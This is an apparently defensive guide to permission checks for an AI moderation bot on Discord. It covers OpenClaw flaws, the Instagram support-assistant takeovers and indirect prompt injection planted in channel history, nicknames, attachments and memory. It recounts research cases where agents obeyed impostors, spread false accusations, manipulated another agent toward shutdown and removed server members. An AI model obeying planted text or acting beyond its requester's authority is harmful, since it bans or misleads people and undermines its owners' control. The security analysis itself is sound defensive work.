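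Several researchers tried to pose as the owner by copying the owner's name and failed before one succeeded. The method worked again after the two-week study, in the eleventh case, when a researcher posing as Chris reported an invented emergency and asked Ash to tell others. Ash emailed the accusation, which named a supposed attacker, to its whole mailing list and to people outside it.

Ash's refusal in the first channel existed only as text in that conversation. If the program had stored a block under the researcher's user ID, the block would also have applied in the private channel, whatever name the researcher was using.

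### Allowlists that accepted names

In Ash's case, a model relied on a display name. Until 2026, parts of OpenClaw's ordinary code also relied on display names to check allowlists, which determine whose messages the program accepts. OpenClaw calls this setting allowFrom, and messages from senders not on the list should never reach the model.

The OpenClaw components that connect to chat platforms had 35 security advisories in February 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 13 to names that senders can change. Another 10 concern failures to verify that a message really came from the platform, and the remaining 12 concern leaked credentials and injected content. By mid-April, these components accounted for 119 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories.

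OpenClaw's code for Nextcloud Talk, a chat program for organisations, compared each list entry with the sender's fixed ID and display name, and accepted a match with either. The fix removed the display name comparison. The developers also knew that the Telegram code matched names, because they had a test confirming that the list accepted usernames. When they fixed the flaw, they changed the test to check that the list rejected them.

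OpenClaw connected to 15 platforms, and the code for each had its own version of the check, so fixing one left the others unchanged. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reports that a security engineer, Philip Garabandic, later used an AI-driven tool to search for repeats of OpenClaw's earlier flaws and found five more, including one for Discord and one for Slack.

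According to *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, anyone with a Discord account could exploit the Discord flaw by changing their display name to match an entry in allowFrom, which gave them access meant for somebody else. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, adds that a person's global name, their display name across all servers, could also match. The flaw affects all versions before 2026.5.7, and NVD (2026), the US government's database of software flaws, also lists the first beta of 2026.5.7 as affected.

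CVE-2026-53823 is the equivalent flaw for Slack, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53823* (2026) lists versions before 2026.5.3 as affected. The advisory in OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) also gives 2026.5.3 as the first patched version, but lists 2026.5.3-1 as the last affected one. These are consistent because npm, which distributes OpenClaw, orders a version with a hyphenated suffix before the plain number. An operator who doesn't want to rely on this ordering can install 2026.5.7 or later, which includes both fixes.

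Both flaws score 8.6 out of 10 on version 4 of CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. On version 3 they score 8.1, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) for Discord and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49027* (2026) for Slack. The scores are high because the attacker needs only an ordinary account, doesn't need help from a victim, and may be able to read private data and change things.

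A CVSS score doesn't account for how each operator has set up the bot. If Dev had listed only user IDs, Ana would have had no name to copy. OpenClaw's Discord moderation tools are also off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Discord access control*. The danger was greatest for operators who had both listed names and turned on powerful tools.

### How the wrong ID gets onto the list

Published accounts disagree about when OpenClaw compared the names. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823* says that the Slack code looked for the sender's current display name in the list each time a message arrived. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, which draws on a published analysis of the flaws, says that the program built its list of trusted IDs at startup by looking up names, even if it correctly compared user IDs when a message arrived.

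Suppose Dev's server uses the second process, and Dev writes "Carla" in the settings. Ana changes her display name to Carla and waits for the program to restart. As it starts, the program looks for an account with that name, finds Ana's and stores her user ID as trusted. When Ana then writes to the bot, her ID matches the stored one. The program compares the IDs correctly, but its list of trusted users is wrong and may no longer include Carla.

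When the program checks names affects how long Ana keeps her access and how easily Dev can discover it. If it checks them at each message, she loses access when she gives up the name. If it checks them only at startup, she can change her name back immediately and stay trusted at least until the next restart. Her display name would then look normal to Dev, and the log would show two matching IDs, so he would have to check which person each trusted ID belongs to.

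The maintainers' advisory fits either explanation, but an earlier repair shows how this kind of lookup can enter a program. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* (2026) describes a Discord flaw in which OpenClaw simplified names before comparing them, so two different names could match. From version 2026.2.22, the program preferred a user ID that it had looked up from the name. This addressed the false matches, but the settings file still contained names, so the result depended on which account had the name at the time of the lookup.

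A display name can even pass for an ID. Vibe Security Radar describes a flaw in an OpenClaw setting that gives particular senders access to particular tools. Entries in the setting were not labeled as IDs or names, so a display name could match an entry that the operator had meant as an ID. If Dev's settings listed Carla's ID without a label, Ana could get Carla's tools by using those digits as her display name. The fix is to label each entry with its type and compare it only with the sender's field of that type.

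### The fix and the remaining override

After the fix, the Slack code accepts only user IDs by default, according to SecureLayer7. An operator can restore name matching with the dangerouslyAllowNameMatching setting. Discord has the same setting, which OpenClaw also leaves off by default and recommends only as an emergency compatibility measure.

Even with the override off, an operator can list people by name, although the Discord code accepts only IDs for roles. The program resolves those names and keeps the results until the settings change. OpenClaw recommends using IDs, and its security audit warns about names. Dev should therefore leave the override off and replace every name in his settings with an ID.

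Replacing usernames with numeric IDs needs some care. When OpenClaw stopped accepting Telegram usernames, it added a repair command that looks up the account that holds each listed username and writes its numeric ID into the settings. Without this command, approved users would have lost access after the update. But if a username has already passed to somebody else, the command makes the new holder permanently trusted. For Microsoft Teams, the code change *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in (#24907)* describes a setup wizard that resolves names to IDs during configuration. That is safer than a lookup at every restart, provided the operator checks the result. Dev has only a few moderators, so he can copy each one's ID by hand from an account he knows is theirs.

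### Taking IDs from events and looking up roles

Dev's program should take the sender's user ID only from the event that Discord delivers over the bot's authenticated connection. Its settings should identify people and roles only by ID. It should look up a person's roles each time it needs them rather than keep its own list of moderators.

If Dev removes Carla's moderator role at noon, a program that copied the list of moderators that morning will still treat her as a moderator in the evening. Checking the sender's current roles usually takes no extra work, because the event for a message on a server includes their role IDs. If the bot then spends several minutes on a request, or waits for somebody to confirm it, the program should fetch the roles from Discord again just before it acts.

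Private messages on Discord don't include the sender's roles, because they aren't tied to a particular server. The program must therefore ask Discord about the sender or refuse to moderate from private messages. In OpenClaw, for example, an operator can open private messages to everyone who can currently see a chosen channel, such as one for moderators. When someone writes, the program asks Discord whether that user ID belongs to a server member who can see the channel. If the lookup fails for any reason, the program treats the sender as unauthorised. This is called failing closed, and it means that a fault may temporarily lock out authorised people but won't give anyone else access.

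### Stolen accounts

Even a program that does all this can identify only the account that sent a message. If somebody steals Carla's account, the thief's messages arrive with her user ID and roles, so both the program and Discord will treat the thief as Carla.

In the fifteenth case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher tested how two agents, Doug and Mira, would respond to a report of stolen accounts. He emailed them from his own address, claiming to be their owner, Andy. He wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and that the agents should stop listening to the "fake Andy" while the real one recovered the accounts. Both agents recognised the email as an attempt to manipulate them and refused.

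The two agents were right, but their method of checking was poor. They asked on Discord whether Andy was really Andy, and he replied, "I am still me, your creator". Both agents treated this as proof, but a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. Shapira and colleagues call this circular verification. The agents then agreed with each other, but this added no evidence because both were relying on the same Discord account.

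The researcher also offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof. The agents refused these too, and Doug objected that accepting them would let the researcher "define what counts as proof". Refusing was sensible, but it left a genuine owner who had lost his account with no way to regain the agents' trust.

If Dev notices strange activity on Carla's account, he can check with her, without involving the bot, by calling a phone number she gave him beforehand that a thief would not control. He can remove the account's moderator role while he checks whether it was stolen. If the program checks current roles before each action, the account loses its powers over the bot immediately. Until someone notices the theft, only limits on what a moderator can do through the bot will reduce the damage.

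If someone steals Dev's own account, the theft is harder to deal with because that account can change the bot's settings and the roles themselves. Dev can prepare by appointing a second administrator, but Discord will let that person remove Dev's role only if their own role is above it. This doesn't work if Dev owns the server.

### Relays and webhooks

Some servers copy messages from another chat platform into a Discord channel. The relay program often posts them through a Discord webhook, a web address that lets an outside program post under any name. The event then contains the webhook's ID, and the person who wrote the message appears only as a name supplied by the relay. Dev's program can recognise these messages because Discord marks them in the event data, and it should give their authors no rank. If Dev added the webhook's ID to the list of moderators so that Carla could use the relay,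 he would also give moderator rank to everyone else who uses it.

"Webhook" also describes traffic in the other direction, where a platform delivers messages to a bot by sending web requests to its address. Anyone who discovers that address can send a request there too, with any user ID in it, so these platforms add a cryptographic signature that only they can produce. The program must verify the signature before relying on anything in the request. Suwansathit and colleagues count ten advisories in which OpenClaw accepted requests without this check, often because of exceptions for requests that seemed to come from the same machine or through a trusted intermediary. One exception, for the telephone and messaging service Twilio, was a documented option described as "less secure".

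Dev's program receives Discord messages over a connection it opened itself, so there is no address where strangers can send forged messages. If he added a platform that delivers messages by web request, he would have to start verifying signatures.

### One person on several platforms

A user ID is fixed and unique only within the system that assigned it. On Matrix, a chat network made up of many independent servers, a full ID consists of a short name and the name of the user's home server, so two people on different servers can have the same short name. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026) describes a flaw in which OpenClaw checked senders against its allowlist by short name alone. An outsider could therefore register a trusted person's short name on another server and match the allowlist. A program that serves several platforms should store the platform with every ID, and on Matrix the home server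 as well.

If Carla also wants to use the bot from Telegram, Dev has to record which Telegram account is hers. OpenClaw lets an operator define a group with a separate list of IDs for each platform, which avoids matching people by name. But the program cannot verify that two IDs belong to the same person. If Dev added the Telegram ID because someone there claimed to be Carla, that account's access still depends on an unverified claim in a message. A safer procedure is to send a short-lived code to Carla's Discord account and have her enter it from Telegram, which shows that the same person controls both accounts at that moment.

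Once Dev has linked Carla's Discord and Telegram accounts, a thief can steal whichever is easier. Someone who takes over her Telegram account gets whatever powers Dev has given it, even if her Discord account is well protected. Dev can limit the damage by letting linked accounts ask the bot questions but not ban anyone.

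## Checking the requester's rank before each action

The permission check compares the model's tool call with the requester's user ID and roles before the program sends anything to Discord:

```
check(event, call):
    requester = event.author_id        # never from call.arguments
    rule      = policy[call.tool]      # no rule for this tool: refuse
    place     = rule.channel or event.channel

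    refuse unless bot has rule.permission in place
    refuse unless requester has rule.permission in place
    if call has a target:
        refuse unless bot outranks call.target
        refuse unless requester outranks call.target
    refuse unless rule allows this requester, channel and call
    allow

    # a lookup that fails counts as a refusal
```

The two tests of the bot repeat what Discord will check anyway, but they let the bot give a clear explanation instead of failing halfway through the action, as a developer guide from the hosting company FalixNodes points out. Only Dev's program can run the other tests.

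The announce tool always posts in the announcements channel, so Carla needs permission to post there, wherever she makes the request. The permissions for timeouts, kicks and bans apply to the whole server, and channel settings don't change them. For those tools, the channel where she makes the request matters only if Dev's policy restricts where requests can be made, for example if he accepts ban requests only in a private moderators' channel.

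The program should use the requester's ID it stored at the start of a run for every tool call in that run. If it looked up the author of the latest message instead, and Carla wrote "what's going on?" while the model was working on a ban that Ana had asked for, the program would check Carla's rank instead of Ana's. If the program combines messages from several people into one run, it should allow only actions that all of them are permitted to take.

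The target's ID still comes from the model, which may have copied the wrong one. The check can't detect that, but it limits the mistake to people ranked below the requester. The program should look up the target's roles itself. Someone who has left the server has no roles and counts as position 0. If the lookup fails, the target's rank is unknown and the program must refuse the action. The server's owner needs a special case because the owner outranks everyone, even without any roles.

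### Tools for each rank

On Dev's server, the policy gives each rank these powers:

| Tool | Member (Ana) | Helper (Ben) | Moderator (Carla) | Administrator (Dev) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search history | Channels she can read | Channels he can read | Channels she can read | All channels |
| Time out | No | Members | Members and helpers | Members, helpers and moderators |
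| Kick | No | No | Members and helpers | Members, helpers and moderators |
| Ban | No | No | Members and helpers | Members, helpers and moderators |
| Announce | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read the moderation log | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Dev doesn't have to keep most of this in a file. If the program checks Discord for Carla's Ban Members permission, she can ban through the bot exactly when she can ban by hand, and a change to her role affects both at once. Some servers deliberately don't give moderators these permissions, so that every ban goes through a bot and its log. On those servers, the program needs its own table of role IDs and the tools each role may use.

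If Dev adds an eighth tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the check refuses everyone. Carla will complain, and he will fix it. If the check instead let everyone use tools without a rule, Ana could use the new one and would have no reason to report the mistake.

### When Ben asks for a ban on Carla

Suppose Ben argues with Carla and asks the bot to ban her. The model writes the tool call. Discord would accept the call because the bot has the Ban Members permission and its role is above Carla's. The check blocks it because Ben doesn't have that permission.

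Ben then asks for a timeout instead, which tests the check better because he has permission to time people out. A program that checked only his permissions would let him silence a moderator for up to 28 days. The check blocks the request because Carla's role is above his. Discord would also have blocked it if Ben had tried from his own account, because the role order restricts people as well as bots, as MEE6's *Role Too Low in Hierarchy* explains.

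| Request | Discord's tests of the bot | Requester has the permission | Requester outranks the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: ban Carla | Pass | No | No | Refused |
| Ben: ban Carla | Pass | No | No | Refused |
| Ben: time out Carla | Pass | Yes | No | Refused |
| Ben: time out Ana | Pass | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Carla: ban another moderator | Pass | Yes | No, equal | Refused |
| Carla: ban Dev | Fail | Yes | No | Refused |

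After a refusal, the program returns an error to the model, which may then try something else, such as a kick instead of the ban. This does no harm if the program checks every call separately. Dev should avoid having the program approve a request once and then run the remaining calls without further checks.

### Hiding tools and refusing calls

Dev could also leave the ban tool's description out of the model's context whenever a member or helper is asking. Ana would then have much less to gain by arguing with the model, and the bot would waste less time on calls the program would reject.

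OpenClaw can do something similar by routing people's messages to different agents based on their role IDs. Moderators' messages could go to an agent with moderation tools, and everyone else's to one without them.

Hiding tools can't replace the check, however. Ben needs the timeout tool for members, so the program has to show it to him, but a list of tools can't specify that he may use it on Ana and not on Carla. The list can also go out of date. If Dev removes Carla's role while the bot is working on her request, the model still has the tools it received at the start.

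A model can also call a tool that isn't on its current list. It may have seen the name earlier in a conversation that Carla began and Ana joined, or it may guess an obvious name like "ban_member". If the program runs any function whose name matches, the hidden tool will still work. Hiding a tool only makes the model less likely to call it, so the program also has to check the requester's rank before running the function and refuse if it is too low.

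OpenClaw checks authorisation when someone runs one of its typed commands. Unauthorised people may still see the commands in Discord's menus, but if they run one, the program replies "not authorized".

### A check that used the wrong identity

In February 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers disclosed a flaw in this part of its moderation tools, CVE-2026-27484. According to OSV's *GHSA-wh94-p5m6-mr7j* (2026), when a request came through a tool call, the code for timeouts, kicks and bans took the sender's identity from the request's parameters. The model fills in those parameters, so if Ana could get it to write Carla's user ID in the sender field, the program would treat the request as Carla's.

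Miggo's *CVE-2026-27484*, an analysis of the repair, locates the fault in two functions. One carried out moderation commands without a proper authorisation check. The other called it without passing on the sender's true ID, so even a proper check in the first function would have been unreliable. The repair took the ID from the program's own record of the incoming message, in a field called requesterSenderId, and checked whether that person had the Discord permission for the action.

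The advisory gives 2026.2.18 as the planned fixed release. NVD's *CVE-2026-27484* also names 2026.2.18 but links to the release notes for 2026.2.19, and Mend.io's *CVE-2026-27484* (2026) lists every version before 2026.2.19 as affected. An operator who installs 2026.2.19 or later is safe by either account.

OpenClaw's later code change, *refactor(security): centralize trusted sender checks for discord moderation*, shows how the repaired check works. The check requires the Moderate Members permission for a timeout, Kick Members for a kick, and Ban Members for a ban. The function that dispatches the program's chat actions now refuses all three if the tool call has no trusted sender.

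Two weaknesses remain in that version. The function that checks permissions receives the server's ID, the sender's ID and the required permission, but not the target's ID, so it can't compare the sender's rank with the target's. On Dev's server, it would let Ben time out Carla.

The same function skips the check when there is no sender ID. The developers did this for commands that an operator runs by hand, which have no Discord sender. This is safe as long as the earlier function catches every tool call without an ID, but that function recognises tool calls by accompanying data that could also be missing. A future route that supplied neither the ID nor that data would pass both tests. It would be safer to refuse any request without a sender ID unless it is explicitly marked as a manual command.

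### Why the flaw scored so low

On version 4 of CVSS, the flaw scores 2.3 out of 10, which counts as low. The display-name flaws in OpenClaw's allowlists scored 8.6. GitHub, which assigned the low score, judged that the attacker needs some existing access, that the server must have a particular setup, and that the only damage is a slight loss of availability. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27484* gives 4.3 on version 3.1, with slight damage to integrity and none to availability. The scorers evidently weren't sure whether a wrongful ban harms integrity or availability.

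Both scores measure harm to computer systems, but the ban harms Carla and leaves OpenClaw running normally. Version 4 has separate entries for damage to other systems, but GitHub set all of them to none, even though the ban takes effect on Discord. The score also can't account for what the attacker might do next. If Ana bans the only two moderators who are awake and then starts a raid, the raid does more damage than the ban.

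The score is lower because the attack requires a special setup, in which moderation tools are enabled and the bot has the matching permissions. Anyone who runs OpenClaw as a moderation bot already has this setup, so in Dev's case the requirement would not stop an attacker.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-27484* includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that lists no known exploitation. This is somewhat reassuring, but CISA would be unlikely to hear about a wrongful ban on a small game server. An operator who installs updates in order of severity score would have installed the fix for this flaw late.

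### Switches and verified flags

OpenClaw has switches that turn groups of Discord actions on or off. The switches for moderation, roles and the bot's displayed status are off by default. Most others are on, including those for sending messages, searching, and managing channels and permissions. With these defaults, the agent can't ban anyone but can post wherever its account is allowed to.

The moderation switch covers timeouts, kicks and bans together. If Dev used OpenClaw and wanted only timeouts, he would turn the switch on and withhold the Kick Members and Ban Members permissions from the bot's account. The switch also applies to every requester, so the rank check has to distinguish Carla from Ana.

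Quickchat, the product in Grudzień's guide, makes that distinction with a flag called author_is_admin. Quickchat sets the flag for every message according to the sender's Discord permissions, and nothing in the conversation can change it. The operator sets an action such as banning to run only when the flag is true. Quickchat checks this condition after the model calls the action but before any request goes to Discord. The flag is absent in private messages, so the action never runs there.

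Carla is a moderator without the Administrator permission, so this condition would exclude her. Quickchat offers narrower flags for such cases, including author_can_ban, author_can_kick and author_can_moderate_members. Grudzień also recommends testing the condition by sending the same message from an administrator's account and an ordinary one. The ordinary account should get a refusal, and the log should show that no request reached Discord.

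Each condition applies only to the action it is attached to. Grudzień tells readers to protect kicks, bans and unbans, and mentions that many servers also protect timeouts, role changes and announcements. His bot is also supposed to stay in a moderators-only channel. On a server like Dev's, where every member can address the bot, an operator who protected only kicks, bans and unbans would leave Ana free to ask the bot for a scam announcement.

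The flags also describe only the requester. For a junior moderator, author_can_ban is true whether the target is a spammer or the head moderator, and Discord will accept either ban if the bot's role is above both targets' roles. An operator with several ranks of moderators also needs to compare the requester's rank with the target's.

### The smallest set of powers for the bot's account

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the powers it needs for its job. It matters here because any check can contain a mistake. Even if a check fails, Discord will still block any action that the bot's account doesn't have permission to take.

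Dev's seven tools need six permissions, which a Discord invitation link encodes as 1099511696390. Grudzień's link grants four more: Manage Roles, Manage Channels, and two for creating threads and writing in them.

Dev should leave out Manage Roles in particular. According to Discord, a bot with this permission can assign roles below its own, edit them, and add any permission to them that the bot itself has. Dev's bot must rank above the moderators to act against them, so with Manage Roles it could make Ana a moderator or give every helper the right to ban. Dev's check reads people's roles from Discord, so it would then correctly find that Ana has Ban Members.

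The same reasoning rules out the Administrator permission, which operators sometimes grant to stop permission errors. It overrides the settings that keep an account out of private channels. On servers that require two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), Discord disables seven sensitive permissions for moderators who don't use it: Administrator, Manage Server, Manage Channels, Manage Roles, Manage Messages, Kick Members and Ban Members. Dev's bot needs only the last two. On these servers, the bot's owner must also use two-factor authentication for any of the seven to work for the bot.

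A tool can also be narrow enough to need no rank check. Grudzień describes an action that gives a role to any member who writes a secret phrase. The model supplies no parameters. The program takes the speaker's ID from the event data, and the operator sets the role's ID in advance. If Ana fools the model, she only gets a harmless role that she could have earned by learning the phrase, because she can't choose another role or another person.

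### Keeping the permission table out of the bot's reach

A check offers no protection if the bot can rewrite the rules that the check uses. Dev might want to add a tool for changing the policy, so that he could tell the bot in chat to let helpers kick people. Even if only he could use the tool, the model would still write the new rule, and text that someone else planted in the material it read for him could influence what it wrote.

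OpenClaw has a tool of this kind, which lets the agent change the program's settings on the owner's behalf. A guard in the code was supposed to stop the agent from changing sensitive settings, but the guard failed repeatedly in the first months of 2026.

In versions before 2026.3.28, an agent could silently turn off the requirement that a person approve commands before they run, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41349* (2026). The maintainers accepted the report as a real flaw in an assessment reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32321* (2026), though they could have argued that the owner had chosen to trust the agent with the tool.

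The guard still did not protect several groups of settings, including those for plugins, the sandbox that isolates commands, and authentication to OpenClaw's control program. Version 2026.4.20 added these to the protected list, according to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026). But the guard was still a denylist, which permits everything not on it. The developers updated the list by hand, and it fell behind as OpenClaw gained new settings. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes settings that remained unprotected after that fix, such as those for running commands, forwarding credentials and the operator's own policies. Changes to them would survive a restart.

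Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The agent can now change only a few settings for its prompts, its model and when it responds to mentions. The guard rejects changes to all other settings, including any added later. Only the owner could use the tool, but the advisory still rates the flaw as high severity because the model "is not a trusted principal". Since the agent can still change some prompt settings, an operator shouldn't rely on a rule in the prompt to control who may ban users.

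Another flaw, in OpenClaw's /allowlist command, came even closer to Dev's permission table. The command edits the lists of who may talk to the agent. According to GitLab's advisory database, any person or program allowed to send messages through OpenClaw's control program could use the command to change those lists, even though changing the same settings directly required administrator access. The developers had already added an administrator check to two similar commands but missed this one. OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* (2026) includes the proposed fix, which is to require administrator access before the command writes anything.

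Dev's simplest protection is to have no such tool. He can keep the policy in a file that the bot's program can read but not write, and edit it from his own computer. This is somewhat less convenient on the rare occasions when the policy changes.

### The Instagram takeovers

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through a support assistant that could send password reset links. Meta, Instagram's owner, had introduced the assistant to help people who were locked out. Like Dev's bot, it could do something for users that they couldn't do themselves, and it failed to establish whether the person asking had any right to the account.

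The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that attackers made themselves appear to be in the account holder's region and asked the assistant to use a new email address. The assistant sent a confirmation code to that address, followed by a reset link. The code confirmed only that the attacker had access to the new address. Where Meta asked for a video selfie, attackers reportedly generated one from the victim's public photographs. The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

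Meta gave its own explanation in a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), dated 5 June. According to the letter, the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended", but a bug in a separate part of the code meant that the system didn't check the requester's email address against the one on the account. When the addresses didn't match, the system sent the link to the requester's address instead of rejecting it.

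Meta attributes the case to a missing comparison in ordinary code. Press reports said hackers had talked an AI into helping them, and The Decoder calls it a prompt injection at its core. Meta has an interest in defending its assistant, but its explanation fits the reported method, in which the attackers mostly just asked. A model more resistant to manipulation would probably have made little difference, because real customers who have lost access to their email make the same request.

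The sources also disagree about two-factor authentication. The Decoder reports that the attackers bypassed it, and Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites security researchers who said it didn't protect accounts. Meta said in its letter that attackers could log in only to accounts whose holders had not turned it on. Meta had access to the login records but had more reason than the researchers to prefer the milder version.

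The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and which Meta discovered on 31 May. This Week in Security reports that total as a minimum, but Meta's letter to Nebraska describes the state's 37 cases as an upper limit because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. If Meta counted the same way elsewhere, the national figure is also an upper limit.

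Meta turned the assistant off and cancelled the outstanding links. It promised to fix the comparison before turning the assistant back on, and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. The review makes sense because a check protects only the code paths that run it. OpenClaw's developers had the same problem when they protected two commands but missed /allowlist. In Dev's program, every action needs the bot's token, and a single function adds it to each request. If he puts the permission check in that function, every tool must pass it to reach Discord, including tools he hasn't written yet.

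## Instructions planted for a moderator's request to pick up

The permission check compares each tool call with the rank of the person who started the run, regardless of who else wrote text in the context. Suppose Ben, a helper, timed Ana out last week and she wants him banned. The check will block the ban if Ana requests it herself. But Carla is allowed to ban helpers, so Ana can leave an instruction to ban Ben where the bot will read it while working for Carla.

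### From a summary to a ban

1. On Tuesday, Ana argues with another member in the trading channel. One of her messages contains text meant for the bot, telling it to ban Ben. She doesn't mention the bot, so no run starts.
2. On Thursday, Carla asks the bot to summarise the argument. The program takes her user ID from the event and stores it as the requester's.
3. The model calls the history search. The check finds that Carla may read the trading channel and allows the call.
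4. The program adds the messages it found to the context, including Ana's.
5. The model starts on the summary, but it also follows Ana's instruction and emits a call to the ban tool with Ben's user ID.
6. The check finds that Carla has the Ban Members permission and that both she and the bot outrank Ben. It allows the call.
7. The program sends the request, and Discord bans Ben.

Every user ID in this sequence is correct, and every role is up to date. The program's log lists Carla as the requester, so Ben will reasonably conclude that she banned him. Carla asked only for a summary and may not notice the ban, especially if the model doesn't mention it in its reply.

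OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* describes this gap in OpenClaw's controls, which check the sender who started the current turn but "do not authenticate or sanitize other content in that model prompt".

An instruction like Ana's could get Carla banned if Dev asks for the summary, but if Ben asks, the check refuses the ban. Ana can leave her message in the channel and wait, and the model may read it many times. However, she often can't see how the model responded, which makes it harder to improve her wording, and any moderator who reads the channel may find the message and delete it.

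The public contest on indirect injection, which included 272,000 attacks, gives some idea of how often models obey such text. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* quotes success rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user, so it would not have counted a bot that banned Ben and said so in its summary. Dev should therefore expect these models to take wrongful actions more often than the rates suggest, although newer models are probably more resistant.

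### Where a member can leave text

| Place | What Ana does | When the bot reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Channel history | Posts an ordinary message | When someone asks about the channel, or with the next request there |
| Quoted reply | Posts something a moderator is likely to answer | When Carla replies to it and mentions the bot |
| Nickname | Puts text in her name on the server | Whenever the program writes names beside messages |
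| Attachment | Uploads a document or an image containing text | When the program extracts the text or the model views the image |
| Linked page | Posts a link to a page she controls | When the model opens the link |
| Memory | Gets the bot to record something | In any later run that loads the record |
| Scheduled job | Leaves text somewhere the job will look | When the job next runs |

Text in the channel history can reach the model without a search. OpenClaw's *Groups* explains that when the bot responds only to mentions, the program stores the messages it skips and later includes them as context. On Dev's server, this would let Ana's message reach the model even if Carla asked about something else in the same channel. An operator can limit how many stored messages the program includes, or set the limit to zero.

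Nicknames are easy to overlook because the program treats them as labels. Although short, they are text that members choose, and the model reads them with the rest of its input.

Attachments and links can hide an instruction from the people in the channel. Carla may never open a long document that the bot reads in full, and Ana can change a linked page after Carla has looked at it. Images can carry instructions too. In the twelfth case in *Agents of Chaos*, the agent refused to follow an instruction in an image.

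Earlier conversations with the bot are another source. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent with tools and no sandbox can by default search the transcripts of every conversation on the same installation, including other people's. Unless an operator restricts the search to the agent's own conversations, something Ana wrote to the bot in private could turn up in a search it makes for Carla.

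OpenClaw puts boundary markers around outside content and labels it as untrusted. It also removes text that imitates the special markers separating roles, because some self-hosted models would treat an imitation as real. According to OpenClaw, this removal closes one specific bypass and doesn't replace allowlists or approvals. The labels give the model a reason to disregard Ana's instruction, but the model can still follow it.

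### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

The tenth case in *Agents of Chaos* shows what can happen when planted text gets into an agent's memory. OpenClaw agents keep their instructions and long-term memory in files, and they can rewrite both. OpenClaw loads the instruction files into the context on every turn.

Negev, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash, suggested that they write a constitution together, with rules for how Ash should manage the Discord channel. The constitution was in a GitHub Gist, a web page for sharing text files, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file. Negev could keep editing the Gist without Ash noticing, so anything he added later reached Ash as part of a document it had helped write.

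He added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in a particular way. Shapira and colleagues explain that the holidays looked less suspicious than explicit rules. On one holiday, Ash was to talk to different people in different styles, such as pirate jargon. On another, agents could talk only to humans and humans only to agents, and Ash could send professional emails on request without asking permission. The most harmful was a "Security Test Day", on which Ash was to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

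Negev then reminded Ash to read the constitution and act accordingly. Ash refused about half the time, and after each refusal Negev reworded the document, sometimes using what Ash had said when refusing, until Ash complied. On the test day, Ash sent manipulative emails to another agent, Flux, to try to get Flux to shut down. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained the rules, although nobody had told it to.

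Negev also added a table of "banned members", with alleged reasons such as violence or breaches of privacy, and asked Ash to enforce the bans "as the server owner". Ash removed people from the server, including Natalie, one of the researchers. The wording suggests that Ash had the owner's role, which fits the seventh case, where Ash's human owner told Ash that it owned the server. If Ash's account did own the server, Discord would have let it remove anyone.

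The removals were real, and they resulted from a table that looked like ordinary moderation material. Fake authority tags had failed in the same study, but those requests were themselves harmful. Shapira and colleagues conclude that Ash's response to the constitution depended on the wording as well as the behaviour required.

A rank check might well have prevented the removals, because Negev asked for them himself. But it would not have helped if Ash's owner had innocently asked Ash to follow the constitution that day. The request would have passed the check because it came from the owner, and the names would still have come from Negev's table.

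Dev can have the program store a copy of any rules instead of a link, so that later changes to the document don't affect what is stored. The copy may still contain something Ana wrote, so the program should also record whose text went into each memory entry. A list of banned accounts is safer in a file that only moderators can edit, with ordinary code checking user IDs against it.

### Runs with several authors or no requester

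A moderator's request can pick up an earlier instruction even if nobody planted it deliberately. According to OpenClaw, it keeps one continuing conversation for each channel, so Carla's request can follow Ana's earlier messages. Suppose Ana asks for a ban on Ben, the check blocks it, and the bot replies that a moderator would have to approve it. An hour later, Carla writes "yes, go ahead" about a different matter. The model may treat this as the missing approval and call the ban tool again, this time with Carla as the requester.

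Private messages can mix in the same way. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* states that all private messages go into one shared conversation by default, which is convenient for a single owner with several devices. If Dev let members message such a bot privately, Ana's and Carla's messages would end up in the same context. An OpenClaw setting gives each sender a separate conversation, and the security audit recommends it when it detects messages from several people.

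Some runs have no requester. By default, OpenClaw starts a "heartbeat" run every 30 minutes, in which the agent works through a checklist file. It can also run jobs at set times. Discord sends no message event for these runs, so the program has no sender's user ID to check. If the program treated a missing ID as permission, a scheduled run could ban anyone the bot outranks.

Dev could refuse every scheduled call that needs a rank, or the program could store the user ID of whoever created the job and look up that person's roles each time the job runs. But with the second option, if Carla schedules a summary of the trading channel for six every morning, the bot reads Ana's messages with Carla's powers while Carla is asleep. The summary needs only the search and answer tools, so Dev should give the job no others.

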